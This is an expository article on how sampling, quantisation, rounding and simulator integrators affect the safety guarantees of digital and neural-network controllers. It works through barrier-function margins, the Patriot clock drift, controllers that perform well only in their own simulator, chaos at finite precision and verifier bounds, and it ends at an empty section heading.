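# Continuous physical processes on digital hardware: when discretised controllers keep or lose their guarantees

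## What does a digital controller change about a physical process?

A digital controller is a computer that steers a physical process, such as the speed of a car or the angle of an aircraft. The process runs continuously and obeys differential equations, which relate its state at each moment to how fast that state is changing. The computer works in steps. At each step it takes a measurement, calculates a command and sends it out, using numbers from a finite set. Engineers have worked with this mismatch for decades, and it usually does no harm. It matters when someone has proved that the process will stay safe, because such proofs often concern smooth equations and exact real numbers rather than the stepwise, finite-precision calculations the computer performs.

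A learned controller turns measurements into commands using a trained model, usually a neural network, rather than a formula written by an engineer. Nobody can tell from the network's weights how it will respond to a slightly wrong input, so engineers have to rely more on proof.

### One pass round the loop

Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe a cruise controller that serves as a benchmark in a yearly competition for tools that prove properties of neural-network controllers. One car follows another. Its position $x$, speed $v$ and acceleration $a$ obey

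$$x' = v, \qquad v' = a, \qquad a' = -2a + 2c - 0.0001\,v^2,$$

where $c$ is the acceleration that the controller commands and the last term is air drag. The real acceleration chases the command with a lag of about half a second. A network with five layers of 20 neurons takes in the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car in front and the relative speed, and it puts out $c$. It does so every 0.1 seconds. That interval is the sampling period, $T$. The distance must never fall below $10 + 1.4v$, which comes to 52 metres at 30 metres per second.

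At each sampling instant, a sensor produces a voltage that represents the distance, and an analog-to-digital converter turns the voltage into a number. The network computes a command from this number and its other inputs. A digital-to-analog converter turns the command into a physical signal for the actuator (here the engine and brakes), which applies it until the next command arrives. Control engineers call this holding of the command a zero-order hold; for a neural controller, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) defines it as an input that stays constant over each control interval. Meanwhile the car moves, and the cycle repeats with a new distance. The controller and the process, each acting on the other, form the closed loop.

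Something continuous becomes discrete at four places on this path: in time, in the measured value, in the arithmetic and in the action.

The controller gets no new measurements between samples. At 30 metres per second the car travels 3 metres on a single command, and if the driver in front brakes just after a sample, the network can't detect it for almost a tenth of a second. The command can be out of date because it is based on the state at the last sample, which can differ from the present state by at most $T$ times the fastest rate at which the state changes.

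For a linear process the sampled equations can still be exact, as far as they go. Abate, Bessa and colleagues, in *Automated Formal Synthesis of Provably Safe Digital Controllers for Continuous Plants*, start from $x' = Ax + Bu$, where $x$ is now the whole state and $u$ the command, and derive

$$x_{k+1} = A_d x_k + B_d u_k, \qquad A_d = e^{AT}, \qquad B_d = \int_0^T e^{At}\,dt\; B.$$

With a zero-order hold, this gives the true state at each sampling instant but not between instants. The safety requirement that Abate and colleagues prove covers only the sampling instants.

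The hold can even decide whether a controller meets its specification. Another network in the competition pushes a pendulum, with a new command every 0.05 seconds, and has to keep its angle between 0 and 1 radian from the half-second mark to the end of the first second. Four tools proved that it does. The fifth, immrax, can only analyse a network that responds continuously, and under that reading Manzanas Lopez and colleagues show a run from one corner of the starting set that fails to get into the safe range in time. The network and the pendulum are the same in both cases, and the verdicts are opposite. (Here the sampled version is the one that works, which is the reverse of the usual worry.)

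The analog-to-digital converter makes the measured value discrete. Suppose a 12-bit converter covers distances from 0 to 200 metres. It has 4,096 possible outputs, about 4.9 centimetres apart, and outputs the one nearest to the measured distance. Replacing a value from a continuous range with the nearest value in a finite set is called quantisation, and the error here is at most half a step, or about 2.4 centimetres. Beyond 200 metres the converter outputs its largest value, so the error is no longer limited to half a step.

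One pass through the cruise network takes about 1,700 multiplications and a similar number of additions, and the exact result of any of them may need more digits than the computer keeps. The difference between the exact result and the stored number is the rounding error. Each rounding error is tiny, but later layers can amplify the errors from earlier ones, so an engineer can't infer much about the error in the command from the size of one rounding error.

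Finally, a digital controller chooses its action from a finite set. For the cruise controller, this only means rounding $c$ to a value the converter can produce, which has a mild effect. The effect can be larger in VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system in the same competition. Once a second, it gives the pilot one of nine advisories, including "do not climb" and "do not descend". A network scores each advisory, and the system issues the one with the highest score. When two scores are nearly equal, a rounding error in the last digit can change which is higher, so the pilot receives a different advisory, possibly the opposite one.

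### Fixed point and floating point

Fixed point, one of the two main ways computers store fractions, keeps the binary point in one place. *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants* (Abate, Bessa and colleagues, 2017) describes such a format by two counts, $I$ bits for the integer part and $F$ bits for the fraction, with a smallest step of $2^{-F}$. If $F = 4$, the step is 1/16, or 0.0625. The nearest available value to 0.1 is then 0.125, and the nearest to 100.1 is 100.125, so the error is 0.025 in both cases. The absolute error has the same bound everywhere in the range, but the relative error is larger for small numbers. Here it is 25% for 0.1 and about 0.025% for 100.1.

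Floating point stores a number as a few leading digits and a power of two, so the binary point moves. With four significant bits, 0.1, which is $1.6 \times 2^{-4}$, is rounded to $1.625 \times 2^{-4}$, or about 0.1016, an error of under 2 per cent. 100.1 is rounded to 104, because neighbouring values at that size are 8 apart. The relative error has the same bound throughout, while the absolute error grows with the number. The common 32-bit floating-point format keeps 24 significant bits, which limits the relative error of a single rounding to about six parts in a hundred million.

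No finite number of bits can store 0.1 exactly in either format, because its binary expansion, 0.000110011001100…, repeats forever, just as the decimal expansion of one third does.

### Safety invariants and guarantees

A safety invariant is a set of safe states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. Stability means that the process eventually settles at its target. A loop can stay in safe states forever without settling, and Abate and colleagues point out that a stable loop may pass through unsafe states before it settles, typically because it oscillates.

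For example, let $x$ be the deviation from the target, and suppose that each pass round the loop halves it. In exact arithmetic, every interval around zero is then a safety invariant. Now suppose that quantisation and rounding together add an error of up to 0.01 on each pass. The interval from −0.015 to 0.015 is no longer an invariant, since the state 0.015 can go to 0.0075 + 0.01 = 0.0175. The interval from −0.02 to 0.02 is still an invariant, because half of 0.02 plus 0.01 is 0.02. In general, an interval around zero remains an invariant only if it extends at least 0.02 on each side. The accumulated error stays bounded because each pass halves the error left by earlier passes.

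A guarantee is a proved statement that some property holds for every starting state and every disturbance allowed by a list of assumptions. For the cruise controller, the assumptions are that the two cars start at distances and speeds within narrow ranges and that the leader brakes. The conclusion is that the gap stays above the safe distance for the next 5 seconds, whereas a safety invariant would have no time limit. All five tools proved the 5-second guarantee, immrax for a continuously responding network and the other four with the 0.1-second hold. The benchmark's equations don't include a quantised distance or rounding inside the network, so the four sampled proofs account for only one of the four discretisations.

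Beggs and Tucker (2018), in *Analogue-digital systems and the modular decomposition of physical behaviour*, separate the actual behaviour of a process from its measured, modelled and computed behaviour, with an error margin on each. They assume that every measurement lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of the true state. They then require the path calculated from that measurement to stay within a larger distance $\eta$ of the true path until the next measurement. If this holds for every period, the process is guaranteed to avoid the forbidden states as long as the calculated path stays more than $\eta$ away from them. Beggs and Tucker note that without fresh measurements, the predictions would correspond less and less to reality.

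### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office examined the failure for Congress and published its findings in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

After the Patriot's radar first detected a target, the computer predicted where the target would be next and had the radar look only there, in an area called the range gate. The prediction used the target's velocity and the time of the last detection. The system clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, so the computer, which had 24-bit registers, had to convert the count into seconds.

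The count itself was exact. The trouble lay in the constant, one tenth, by which the computer multiplied it. As *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors* sets out, the register held 0.00011001100110011001100 in binary, with the rest of the endless expansion chopped off. That makes the stored tenth too small by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million ticks, and 3.6 million times 0.000000095 is 0.34 seconds. GAO tabulated the drift:

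| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The last column implies a target speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as roughly 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second, which would make the final shift about 575 metres. Either shift is far too large for the system to track its target. Israeli data had shown a 20 per cent shift of the range gate after 8 hours, and Patriot officials said that the system loses its target at 50 per cent. By straight-line extrapolation, the shift would reach 50 per cent after about 20 hours, and the Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100.

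This account does not explain why the rounding error affected tracking. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are too small by the same proportion, the error in their difference is negligible, about a millionth of a second for pulses one second apart. Skeel raised this objection in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, a short article from July 1992, and gave an explanation that covers more than GAO's. He reported that programmers had added a more accurate conversion routine to help with fast ballistic missiles, but had not inserted it in all of the roughly half a dozen places where the program needed it. The computer was therefore subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the whole 0.34-second error stayed in the result.

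Feedback normally makes a controller's old errors fade, as in the halving loop above. The Patriot's clock had no such feedback, so only a restart could correct its error. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. On 21 February the Army warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but it did not say how many hours that meant. Corrected software, released on 16 February, reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

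### The record of incidents

The Patriot did not use a learned controller. It ran conventional software, which Skeel describes as assembly code from 20 years earlier, on a computer designed in the 1970s. The other well-known case, the first Ariane 5 rocket, also involved conventional software. *Disasters due to rounding error* lists this rocket, which flew normally for 36 seconds in June 1996, then veered off course and destroyed itself. The failure was more a range error than a rounding error, because a number was too large for the 16-bit integer that had to hold it.

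Such cases seem to be rare, or at least rarely reported. *Embarrassments due to rounding error* reports that its compiler appealed for examples before a lecture and received 64 messages within two days, but was surprised at how few incidents they contained.

These accidents are not direct evidence about learned controllers. The pendulum result comes from a computer experiment, and whether sampling or rounding has caused any real accident with a learned controller remains an open question. The cause would be hard to establish afterwards. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders chose not to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The drift was discovered because Israeli crews recorded their data. With a neural network, an investigator would need the exact inputs and the exact arithmetic it used to tell a rounding fault from bad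 training.

### Errors that shrink and limits that do not

Engineers can reduce all the numerical errors above, but with trade-offs. Halving $T$ halves the distance the car travels on one command, and adding a bit to the converter halves its step. Two more bits in the Patriot's stored tenth would have cut the clock error by a factor of 16, because both of those bits are ones. The shift after 100 hours would then have been about 43 metres, well inside the range gate. Even rounding the constant to the nearest value instead of chopping it would have cut the drift to a quarter and kept the target in the gate for about 80 hours.

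Faster sampling has to come with finer measurement, though. Suppose a controller estimates its closing speed from two successive distance readings, each off by up to 2.4 centimetres. If the readings are 0.1 seconds apart, the estimate can be wrong by about half a metre per second, and if they are 0.01 seconds apart with the same converter, it can be wrong by about 5 metres per second. Faster sampling can also make proofs harder. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suggest that frequent control steps kept most of the tools from analysing a balancing-pole benchmark with a 0.02-second period, because such steps make a tool's estimates of the reachable states looser.

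Other limits remain no matter how short the time steps are or how many bits represent each number. A controller that uses more than one of its nine advisories must switch between them somewhere, and even the smallest measurement error can change the advisory if the state is close enough to the switching point. More bits narrow the range of states where this can happen but don't eliminate it. Some continuous problems also have no algorithm, so no digital computer can approximate their solutions to every requested accuracy, whatever its speed or word length.

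## How can time steps undo a continuous-time guarantee?

A controller that is safe when it acts at every instant can be unsafe, or even unstable, when it acts only once every $T$ seconds. For example, let $x$ be a robot's distance from a wall, and let the command $u$ set the robot's velocity, so that $x' = u$. The controller follows the rule $u = -kx$ with gain $k > 0$, so the robot approaches the wall at a speed proportional to the remaining distance.

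If the controller acts continuously, then $x' = -kx$ and $x(t) = x(0)e^{-kt}$. For every positive $k$, the distance $x$ shrinks towards zero and never crosses it, so the loop is stable and the set $x \ge 0$ is a safety invariant.

Now suppose the controller measures $x$ every $T$ seconds and holds its command in between. From the distance $x_n$ at sample $n$, the robot moves at the constant speed $-kx_n$ for $T$ seconds, so

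$$x_{n+1} = x_n - kT\,x_n = (1 - kT)\,x_n.$$

With $k = 10$ and a starting distance of 1, the outcome depends entirely on $T$:

| $T$ (seconds) | $1 - kT$ | Next three samples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | Stable and safe |
| 0.15 | −0.5 | −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 | Stable, but goes through the wall |
| 0.25 | −1.5 | −1.5, 2.25, −3.375 | Unstable |

In the middle case, the robot sets off at speed 10 and reaches the wall after 0.1 seconds, but the controller takes no measurement until 0.15 seconds. In the last case, each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove, and after ten samples $x$ is about 58.

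The loop is stable when $1 - kT$ lies strictly between −1 and 1, which means $kT < 2$. Abate and colleagues use the general form of this test, which requires every eigenvalue of the sampled closed loop to have an absolute value below one. Safety needs $1 - kT \ge 0$, or $kT \le 1$. An engineer who tests only for stability will therefore approve every controller with $kT$ between 1 and 2, even though each one causes a collision with the wall.

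Testing safety at the samples would catch the fault here, because the robot moves in a straight line between samples, but it isn't enough for a process with inertia. Suppose a heavier robot, whose command sets its acceleration, is 0.1 metres from the wall at one sample and approaching it at 1 metre per second. If the controller commands an acceleration of 4 metres per second squared away from the wall for half a second, the distance after $t$ seconds is $0.1 - t + 2t^2$ metres. The robot is 0.1 metres from the wall again at the next sample, so both samples look safe, but halfway between them it would have been 2.5 centimetres inside the wall.

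### Barrier functions and the margin for sampling

Control engineers have a general tool for keeping a process in a safe set, the control barrier function. It is a function $h$ of the state that is zero or positive exactly when the state is safe. The usual continuous-time condition, which *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) states in this form, is

$$h' \ge -\gamma h,$$

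where $h'$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under the chosen command and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary $h$ may fall quickly, close to the boundary only slowly, and on the boundary not at all. If a controller meets the condition at every instant and its command doesn't jump as the state changes (technically, it is Lipschitz continuous), the process never leaves the safe set.

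For the first robot, $h = x$ and $h' = u$. With $\gamma = 10$, the condition is $u \ge -10x$, and the rule $u = -10x$ meets it with equality. At the first sample, $x = 1$ and $u = -10$, which satisfies the condition. A hundredth of a second later, $x$ is 0.9 and the condition limits the approach speed to 9, but the robot is still moving at 10. The violation begins immediately after the sample.

The remedy is to demand more than the condition at each sample, by enough to cover whatever can change before the next one. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, worked out how much is enough. Their margin uses Lipschitz constants. A quantity has Lipschitz constant $L$ if it changes by at most $L$ times the distance that the state moves. Let $V$ be the fastest that the state can move. In one period it moves at most $VT$, so a quantity with Lipschitz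 constant $L$ changes by at most $LVT$. Add up the constants for the terms of the barrier condition, call the sum $L$, and require at each sample

$$h'(x_n, u_n) \ge -\gamma h(x_n) + L V T.$$

The original condition then holds throughout the interval, and the continuous-time guarantee comes back. (Breeden and colleagues define $h$ with the opposite sign.)

Suppose the first robot can't exceed speed 10, so $V = 10$. Its $h'$ is the command, which stays constant between samples, so only $\gamma h$ contributes to $L$, and $L = 10$. At $T = 0.05$ the margin is 5, and the condition becomes $u \ge -10x + 5$. The robot now has to stop at $x = 0.5$, which is the distance it could cover at top speed in one period. This is very conservative, since the plain controller was already safe at this $T$. The margin is sufficient but not necessary for safety, and it shrinks only in proportion to $T$.

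A second margin from the same paper is much less wasteful. It uses the curvature of $h$ over time. Suppose that under a held command $h'$ falls at a rate of at most $M$. Then, $\tau$ seconds after the sample,

$$h(t_n + \tau) \ge h_n + \tau h'_n - \tfrac{1}{2}M\tau^2.$$

If the controller ensures $h'_n \ge -h_n/T + \tfrac{1}{2}MT$ at the sample, substitution gives

$$h(t_n + \tau) \ge \left(1 - \frac{\tau}{T}\right)h_n + \tfrac{1}{2}M\tau(T - \tau),$$

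and neither term is negative for any $\tau$ between 0 and $T$. The strip of safe states that the controller may have to avoid now has width $\tfrac{1}{2}MT^2$, so a period ten times shorter makes it a hundred times narrower. For the first robot $M = 0$, and the condition reduces to $u \ge -x/T$. The rule $u = -kx$ meets it exactly when $kT \le 1$, which is the true limit.

Breeden and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot steering round an obstacle of radius 10, with $T = 0.1$. An earlier margin from the literature, which allows for drift that grows exponentially over the period, came to about $10^{50}$. That margin gives a valid guarantee, but no command could satisfy it for this robot, whose top speed is 5. Their first margin was 570, which made the robot turn away from its target, and the curvature-based margin was 0.13. When they added a corridor 0.3 units wide, the controllers with curvature-based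 margins drove through it and the others stopped.

None of these margins contains a Lipschitz constant of the controller. The sampled theorem covers any command that passes the test, however the controller chose it, whereas the continuous-time theorem needs a controller whose output varies smoothly enough. In the simulations, a simple rule that ignored the obstacle produced a command, and an optimiser replaced it with the nearest command that passed. A neural network could replace that rule. The guarantee would then hold only if the filter, the model of the process and the bounds $L$, $V$ and $M$ were all correct.

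Recent work has mostly extended this idea to harder processes. The heavy robot's command affects the distance $p$ only through the velocity $v$, so it doesn't appear in $h'$. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2025) handles such cases by keeping a combined quantity such as $v + \lambda p$ above zero, where $\lambda$ is a positive constant. The approach speed is then at most $\lambda$ times the distance, so the robot can't reach the wall. To cover the time between samples, the paper adds the same kind of correction, half of $T$ times a bound on the second derivative. It proves that a finite bound exists for each interval, but the controller needs the bound's numerical value before the interval begins.

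*Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) gives Lipschitz bounds of this type for groups of cooperating agents. *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) uses a version that allows for moving obstacles and an uncertain model. *Unifying Complementarity Constraints and Control Barrier Functions for Safe Whole-Body Robot Control* (2025) turns the margin into a minimum clearance for robots that obey the same first-order equation as the example here. Larger margins can also leave a controller with no permitted command, especially when several constraints apply at once. Liu and colleagues add an adjustable term to each constraint to make such conflicts less likely.

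### What a simulator does to the process

Engineers usually train learned controllers in simulators, which have their own time steps. A simulator's integrator, the routine that advances the state, replaces the differential equation with a rule for getting from one step to the next. The simplest rule, explicit Euler, assumes that every rate of change stays constant during each step. Applied to $x' = -kx$ with step $T$, it gives $x_{n+1} = (1 - kT)x_n$, the same formula as above.

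That agreement is special to this example. Under a held command, the real process still obeys its own equations between samples, but an integrator changes those equations in a way that depends on the scheme. Consider a weight on a frictionless spring, with $x' = v$ and $v' = -x$, whose energy is proportional to $x^2 + v^2$ and should stay constant. Each explicit Euler step of size $s$ multiplies the energy by $1 + s^2$. With $s = 0.05$, the simulated weight gains about 65% in energy over 10 seconds, and with half that step it still gains 28%.

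The semi-implicit Euler scheme updates the velocity first, then uses the new velocity instead of the old one to update the position. With the same step, the energy oscillates by up to about 5% but doesn't grow. A controller trained under the explicit scheme therefore trains on a spring that behaves differently from the one in the semi-implicit scheme, although both simulators start from the same two equations. Discretisation can also make a process look more stable than it is. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) cites work from 1991 in which large steps made some integrators suppress real chaos.

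### Controllers that work only in their own simulator

How much this affects trained controllers is the subject of an experiment by Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*. They used two standard test problems. In the first, a motor has to swing a pendulum upright and balance it, with

$$\theta'' = 15\sin\theta + 3u,$$

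where $\theta$ is the angle from upright and $u$ lies between −2 and 2. The motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly. In the second, a cart has to swing up and balance a pole by moving along a track. The standard pendulum simulator uses semi-implicit Euler with a step of 0.05 seconds, and the cart simulator uses explicit Euler with a step of 0.01.

For each problem they trained a deep network by reinforcement learning, which rewards the controller for good behaviour in simulated runs. They then distilled it into a small network and into short algebraic formulas, which engineers often prefer because people can read them. For the pendulum they also took a formula published by Landajuela and colleagues. They tested every controller under both schemes, at the original step and at half of it. These are the mean returns for the pendulum over 100 runs, where zero would be perfect:

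| Controller | Semi-implicit, 0.05 (as trained) | Explicit, 0.05 | Semi-implicit, 0.025 | Explicit, 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published formula | −150 | −703 | −318 | −994 |
| Formula tuned by gradient | −207 | −604 | −431 | −910 |
| Formula tuned by evolutionary search | −165 | −659 | −331 | −1,020 |
| Small network (10 neurons) | −157 | −304 | −311 | −290 |
| Deep network | −149 | −138 | −298 | −278 |

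Returns can be compared only between runs with the same step size, because halving the step doubles the number of penalties per second. In the simulator used for training, the published formula and the deep network look equally good. Changing only the numerical scheme makes the formula almost five times worse and the deep network slightly better.

Cyranka and colleagues ran an evolutionary search for the starting states with the worst results, because average returns don't show what goes wrong. Many of these states led to what they call persistent solutions, runs that never come near the upright position. Some were periodic orbits, which repeat forever. Under the explicit scheme at the original step, the published formula has an orbit in which the pendulum makes a full turn every 28 steps, or 1.4 seconds. One of the formulas they derived themselves has a bad orbit even in the simulator it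 was trained in, although its average return there is respectable.

The published formula's orbits also exist at much finer steps, down to a thousandth of a second, under both schemes. As the step shrinks from 0.01 to 0.001, the time for one turn rises from 1.66 to 1.84 seconds under the explicit scheme and falls from 2.02 to 1.87 under the semi-implicit one. The two appear to be closing in on a common value. If so, the exact pendulum equations under a continuously acting version of the formula have this orbit as well, and the coarse training simulator hid it. (The controller acts once per simulator step in these experiments, so a finer step also means more frequent control. At 0.05 seconds, though, the scheme alone makes the difference.)

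### How interval arithmetic proved the bad runs

A plot of a spinning pendulum could be the result of rounding errors. To rule that out, Cyranka and colleagues used interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with two floating-point numbers that enclose the exact value. Every operation rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the exact result lies between them.

The program can prove directly that a bad run of fixed length occurs. It starts from a very narrow interval, runs the simulator on intervals, and checks that the whole interval stays away from the upright position at every step. The intervals widen as the run proceeds, so one run of 1,000 steps needed 163 bits of precision, about three times as many as ordinary double precision provides.

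Proving that an orbit repeats forever needs a different argument, because no program can run forever. The argument puts all the states of a candidate orbit into one list $X$ and defines $G(X)$ as the list of mismatches between each state and the one that the simulator would produce from its predecessor. The first state's predecessor is the last state, allowing for a full turn. $X$ is a true periodic orbit exactly when $G(X) = 0$.

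A numerical search supplies an approximate solution $\bar{X}$. The proof considers the correction step $N(X) = X - A\,G(X)$, where $A$ is roughly the inverse of the derivative of $G$. If $N$ maps a small ball around $\bar{X}$ into itself and brings any two points in it closer together, a classical theorem (Banach's) says that the ball contains exactly one point that $N$ leaves in place, and there $G$ must be zero. This comes down to three numbers. $Y$ bounds the size of the first correction, $Z_0$ bounds how strongly $N$ stretches distances at $\bar{X}$, and $Z_2$ bounds how much that stretching can vary within radius $r$. The proof succeeds if

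$$Z_0 + Z_2 < 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{Y}{1 - Z_0 - Z_2} \le r.$$

Interval arithmetic gives guaranteed values for all three. Because the method treats every state of the orbit at once, the widening of the intervals from step to step is much less of a problem.

These theorems hold for the simulator's step rule in exact arithmetic, so rounding didn't create the orbits. They don't show whether a physical pendulum would follow the same orbits.

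The cart gave similar results. Switching from the explicit scheme to the semi-implicit one lowered the formula's mean return from 334 to 220, but the deep network's only from 383 to 381. The deep network has proven periodic orbits, but in them the pole only wobbles while staying nearly upright. The search found a much worse run for this network at half the training step under the semi-implicit scheme, with an accumulated penalty of about 396,000 over 2,000 steps. At the original step, the worst run it found still had a good score. The penalty includes the cart's speed and is calculated without the rule that normally ends a run when the cart leaves the track. The bad run was simulated but not proven, because the network was too wide for the intervals to stay narrow.

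Cyranka and colleagues conclude that controllers with more parameters are more robust, contrary to the common view that a simple formula is safer to deploy. Their evidence for a general rule is thin, since it comes from two small systems with one deep network for each. It better supports the practical advice that engineers should test a trained controller with a second integrator and a shorter time step, and look for its worst runs as well as its average performance.

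### Chaos in finite arithmetic

In a chaotic process, small differences grow exponentially, so no simulation can follow the true path for long. This matters less for a controller in operation, because each measurement replaces the old prediction, as in the scheme of Beggs and Tucker. If errors double every second, they grow by only about 7% in a sampling period of 0.1 seconds. A long simulation has no measurements to correct it, so engineers generally give up on the exact path and rely on averages, such as the mean drag on an aircraft in turbulent air.

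Averages can fail too. The standard example is the doubling map, which takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops the whole-number part: $x \to 2x \bmod 1$. In binary, that shifts every digit one place to the left and discards the one that crosses the point. Start with six binary digits, 0.101101, which is 0.703125:

| Step | Binary | Decimal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101101 | 0.703125 |
| 1 | 0.011010 | 0.40625 |
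| 2 | 0.110100 | 0.8125 |
| 3 | 0.101000 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.010000 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.100000 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.000000 | 0 |

Each step removes one digit and brings in a zero from the right. After six steps every digit is zero, and $x$ stays at zero. The computer's long-run average is therefore zero, whereas the exact map's is one half for almost every real starting value, because its values spread evenly over the whole interval.

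More digits only postpone the collapse to zero. Boghosian, Coveney and Wang (2019), in *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, report that it takes 23 steps in 32-bit floating point, one for each stored binary digit of the fraction. Double precision stores 52 such digits. Very small starting values last longer because floating point spaces them more finely. Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026), in *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*, followed every 32-bit number from 0 to 1, about a billion of them, and the last one reached zero after 149 steps.

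Boghosian and colleagues found that simulations also go wrong when the multiplier 2 is replaced by other values $\beta$. A computer has finitely many states, so every simulated path eventually enters a loop. They found all the loops for 32-bit numbers, counted how many starting values lead into each, and computed the averages that an infinitely long simulation with infinitely many starts would give. For $\beta = 3/2$ there were only ten loops, the longest with 11,050 steps, whereas the exact map has infinitely many periodic orbits. They then compared averages of powers of $x$, from $x$ to $x^{100}$, with the known exact values. The errors, which would not be obvious from the output as a collapse to zero would be, reached 2.5% for $\beta = 5/4$, 7.5% for $3/2$ and 14% for $4/3$.

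They also claimed that higher precision can't cure the problem. This is proven for even whole-number multipliers, but for the others they were extrapolating from tests with 32-bit numbers. *Periodic orbits in chaotic systems simulated at low precision* (Klöwer, Coveney and colleagues, 2023) repeated the work with more formats and found that 64-bit numbers reproduce the exact distribution far better. It left open whether some error survives at every precision. The paper also points out that the doubling map is unusual because its arithmetic is exact once the starting value has been rounded. In most other systems, rounding errors keep supplying new digits, which prevents that particular collapse. In a simplified model of the atmosphere, the paper found that the loops get exponentially longer as the number of variables grows, so a climate model with a million variables would never complete one.

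The newest results fall between these positions. Ah-Weng and Coveney studied four one-variable maps at every precision from 1 to 24 significant bits. Higher precision generally reduced the error, but not always. For the map $x \to 4x(1-x)$, the long-run statistical error (the average distance by which the computed distribution is misplaced) was 0.016 with 23 bits and 0.097 with 24. Longer runs can also increase the error. With 24 bits and evenly spread starting values, the error for this map fell to about 0.0005 after 95 steps, then rose again to roughly 200 times that. Many short runs would therefore give a better average than one long run. Rounding up or down at random, with probabilities set by the distance to each neighbouring representable value, cut the final error of another map by a factor of 165 at 24 bits but more than doubled it at 11.

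### The reply from shadowing

In a simulation of a chaotic system, the computed path soon diverges from the true path with the same starting value. Mathematicians defend such simulations on the grounds that another true path, with a slightly different starting value, may stay close to the computed path throughout. They say this second path shadows the computed one.

For the doubling map, if each computed step is wrong by at most $\delta$, some true path stays less than $\delta$ from the computed path, however long the run. To construct it, we start at the last computed point and work backwards, each time choosing the predecessor nearest to the computed one. Because the map doubles distances, each step backwards halves them. If the true path is within $e$ of the computed path at one step, it is therefore within $(e + \delta)/2$ at the step before. Starting from $e = 0$, the gap is at most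 $\delta/2$, then $3\delta/4$, and it never reaches $\delta$.

In several dimensions, some directions stretch and others shrink, and the argument runs backwards along the stretching directions and forwards along the shrinking ones. It requires a process in which every direction stretches or shrinks at a definite rate everywhere, and the two kinds of direction never merge. Mathematicians call such a process hyperbolic, and many realistic models are not hyperbolic. *Computed chaos or numerical errors*, a paper sceptical of chaotic simulations in general, cites a review by Do and Lai for the claim that shadowing over long times is impossible for non-hyperbolic systems.

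Even where shadowing holds, it doesn't guarantee correct averages. The computed doubling path has no rounding errors after the start, so it is a true path and the shadowing is perfect. But it starts from one of the exceptional numbers with finitely many digits, so its average is zero instead of one half. Ah-Weng and Coveney also object that a bound on the distance between two paths doesn't, in general, establish whether the true path is typical.

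For safety testing, this makes shadowing more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. If a simulated vehicle ends up 2 metres inside a wall and a true path shadows the run to within a centimetre, the model does allow a crash from nearly the same starting point. If the simulated vehicle stays clear of the wall, the shadowing path shows only that one safe run exists.

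## Why can a network proved safe still fail when it runs?

A simulation covers one starting state at a time. To cover a range of inputs, engineers use a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a neural network has a given property for every input in that range. In VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that issues advisories to pilots, the property might be that "do not climb" always scores higher than "do not descend" when the other aircraft's relative height and climb rate are within certain limits.

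Most verifiers prove such properties for the real-arithmetic model, which is the network treated as a mathematical function and computed without rounding. The aircraft would carry the deployed network, which has the same weights but runs with a particular number format, order of operations and processor. The two can give different outputs for the same input, so a property proved for the model may not hold for the deployed network.

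### How a verifier bounds an output

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, sends ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Take a network with two inputs and two neurons, whose output $y$ is the lead of "do not climb" over "do not descend":

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2 - 1.$$

Suppose $x_1$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and $x_2$ between −0.1 and 0.1. Then $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does $h_1$. The same holds for $h_2$. Adding the two ranges and subtracting 1 puts $y$ between 0.6 and 1.4. Since $y$ is always positive, a few additions are enough to prove that the network selects "do not climb" for all of the infinitely many inputs in this region.

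The bounds are looser than necessary. The lowest $h_1$ requires $x_2 = -0.1$ and the lowest $h_2$ requires $x_2 = 0.1$, but $x_2$ can't take both values at once. Here $h_1 + h_2 = 2x_1$, so $y$ really lies between 0.8 and 1.2. If the network subtracted 1.7 instead of 1, the method would put $y$ between −0.1 and 0.7, and the verifier would have to return "unknown", although the true minimum is 0.1.

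Verifiers such as CROWN and DeepPoly reduce this looseness by passing formulas through the layers that preserve some of the relationships between neurons' values. They are still incomplete, so they sometimes fail to prove a true property. A complete verifier settles every case in principle. MIPVerify, for example, turns the question into an optimisation problem, with an on-off variable for each neuron whose state is uncertain, and has a solver find the lowest possible $y$. The problem is NP-complete, so the running time can become impractical for large networks.

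### Theoretical and practical soundness

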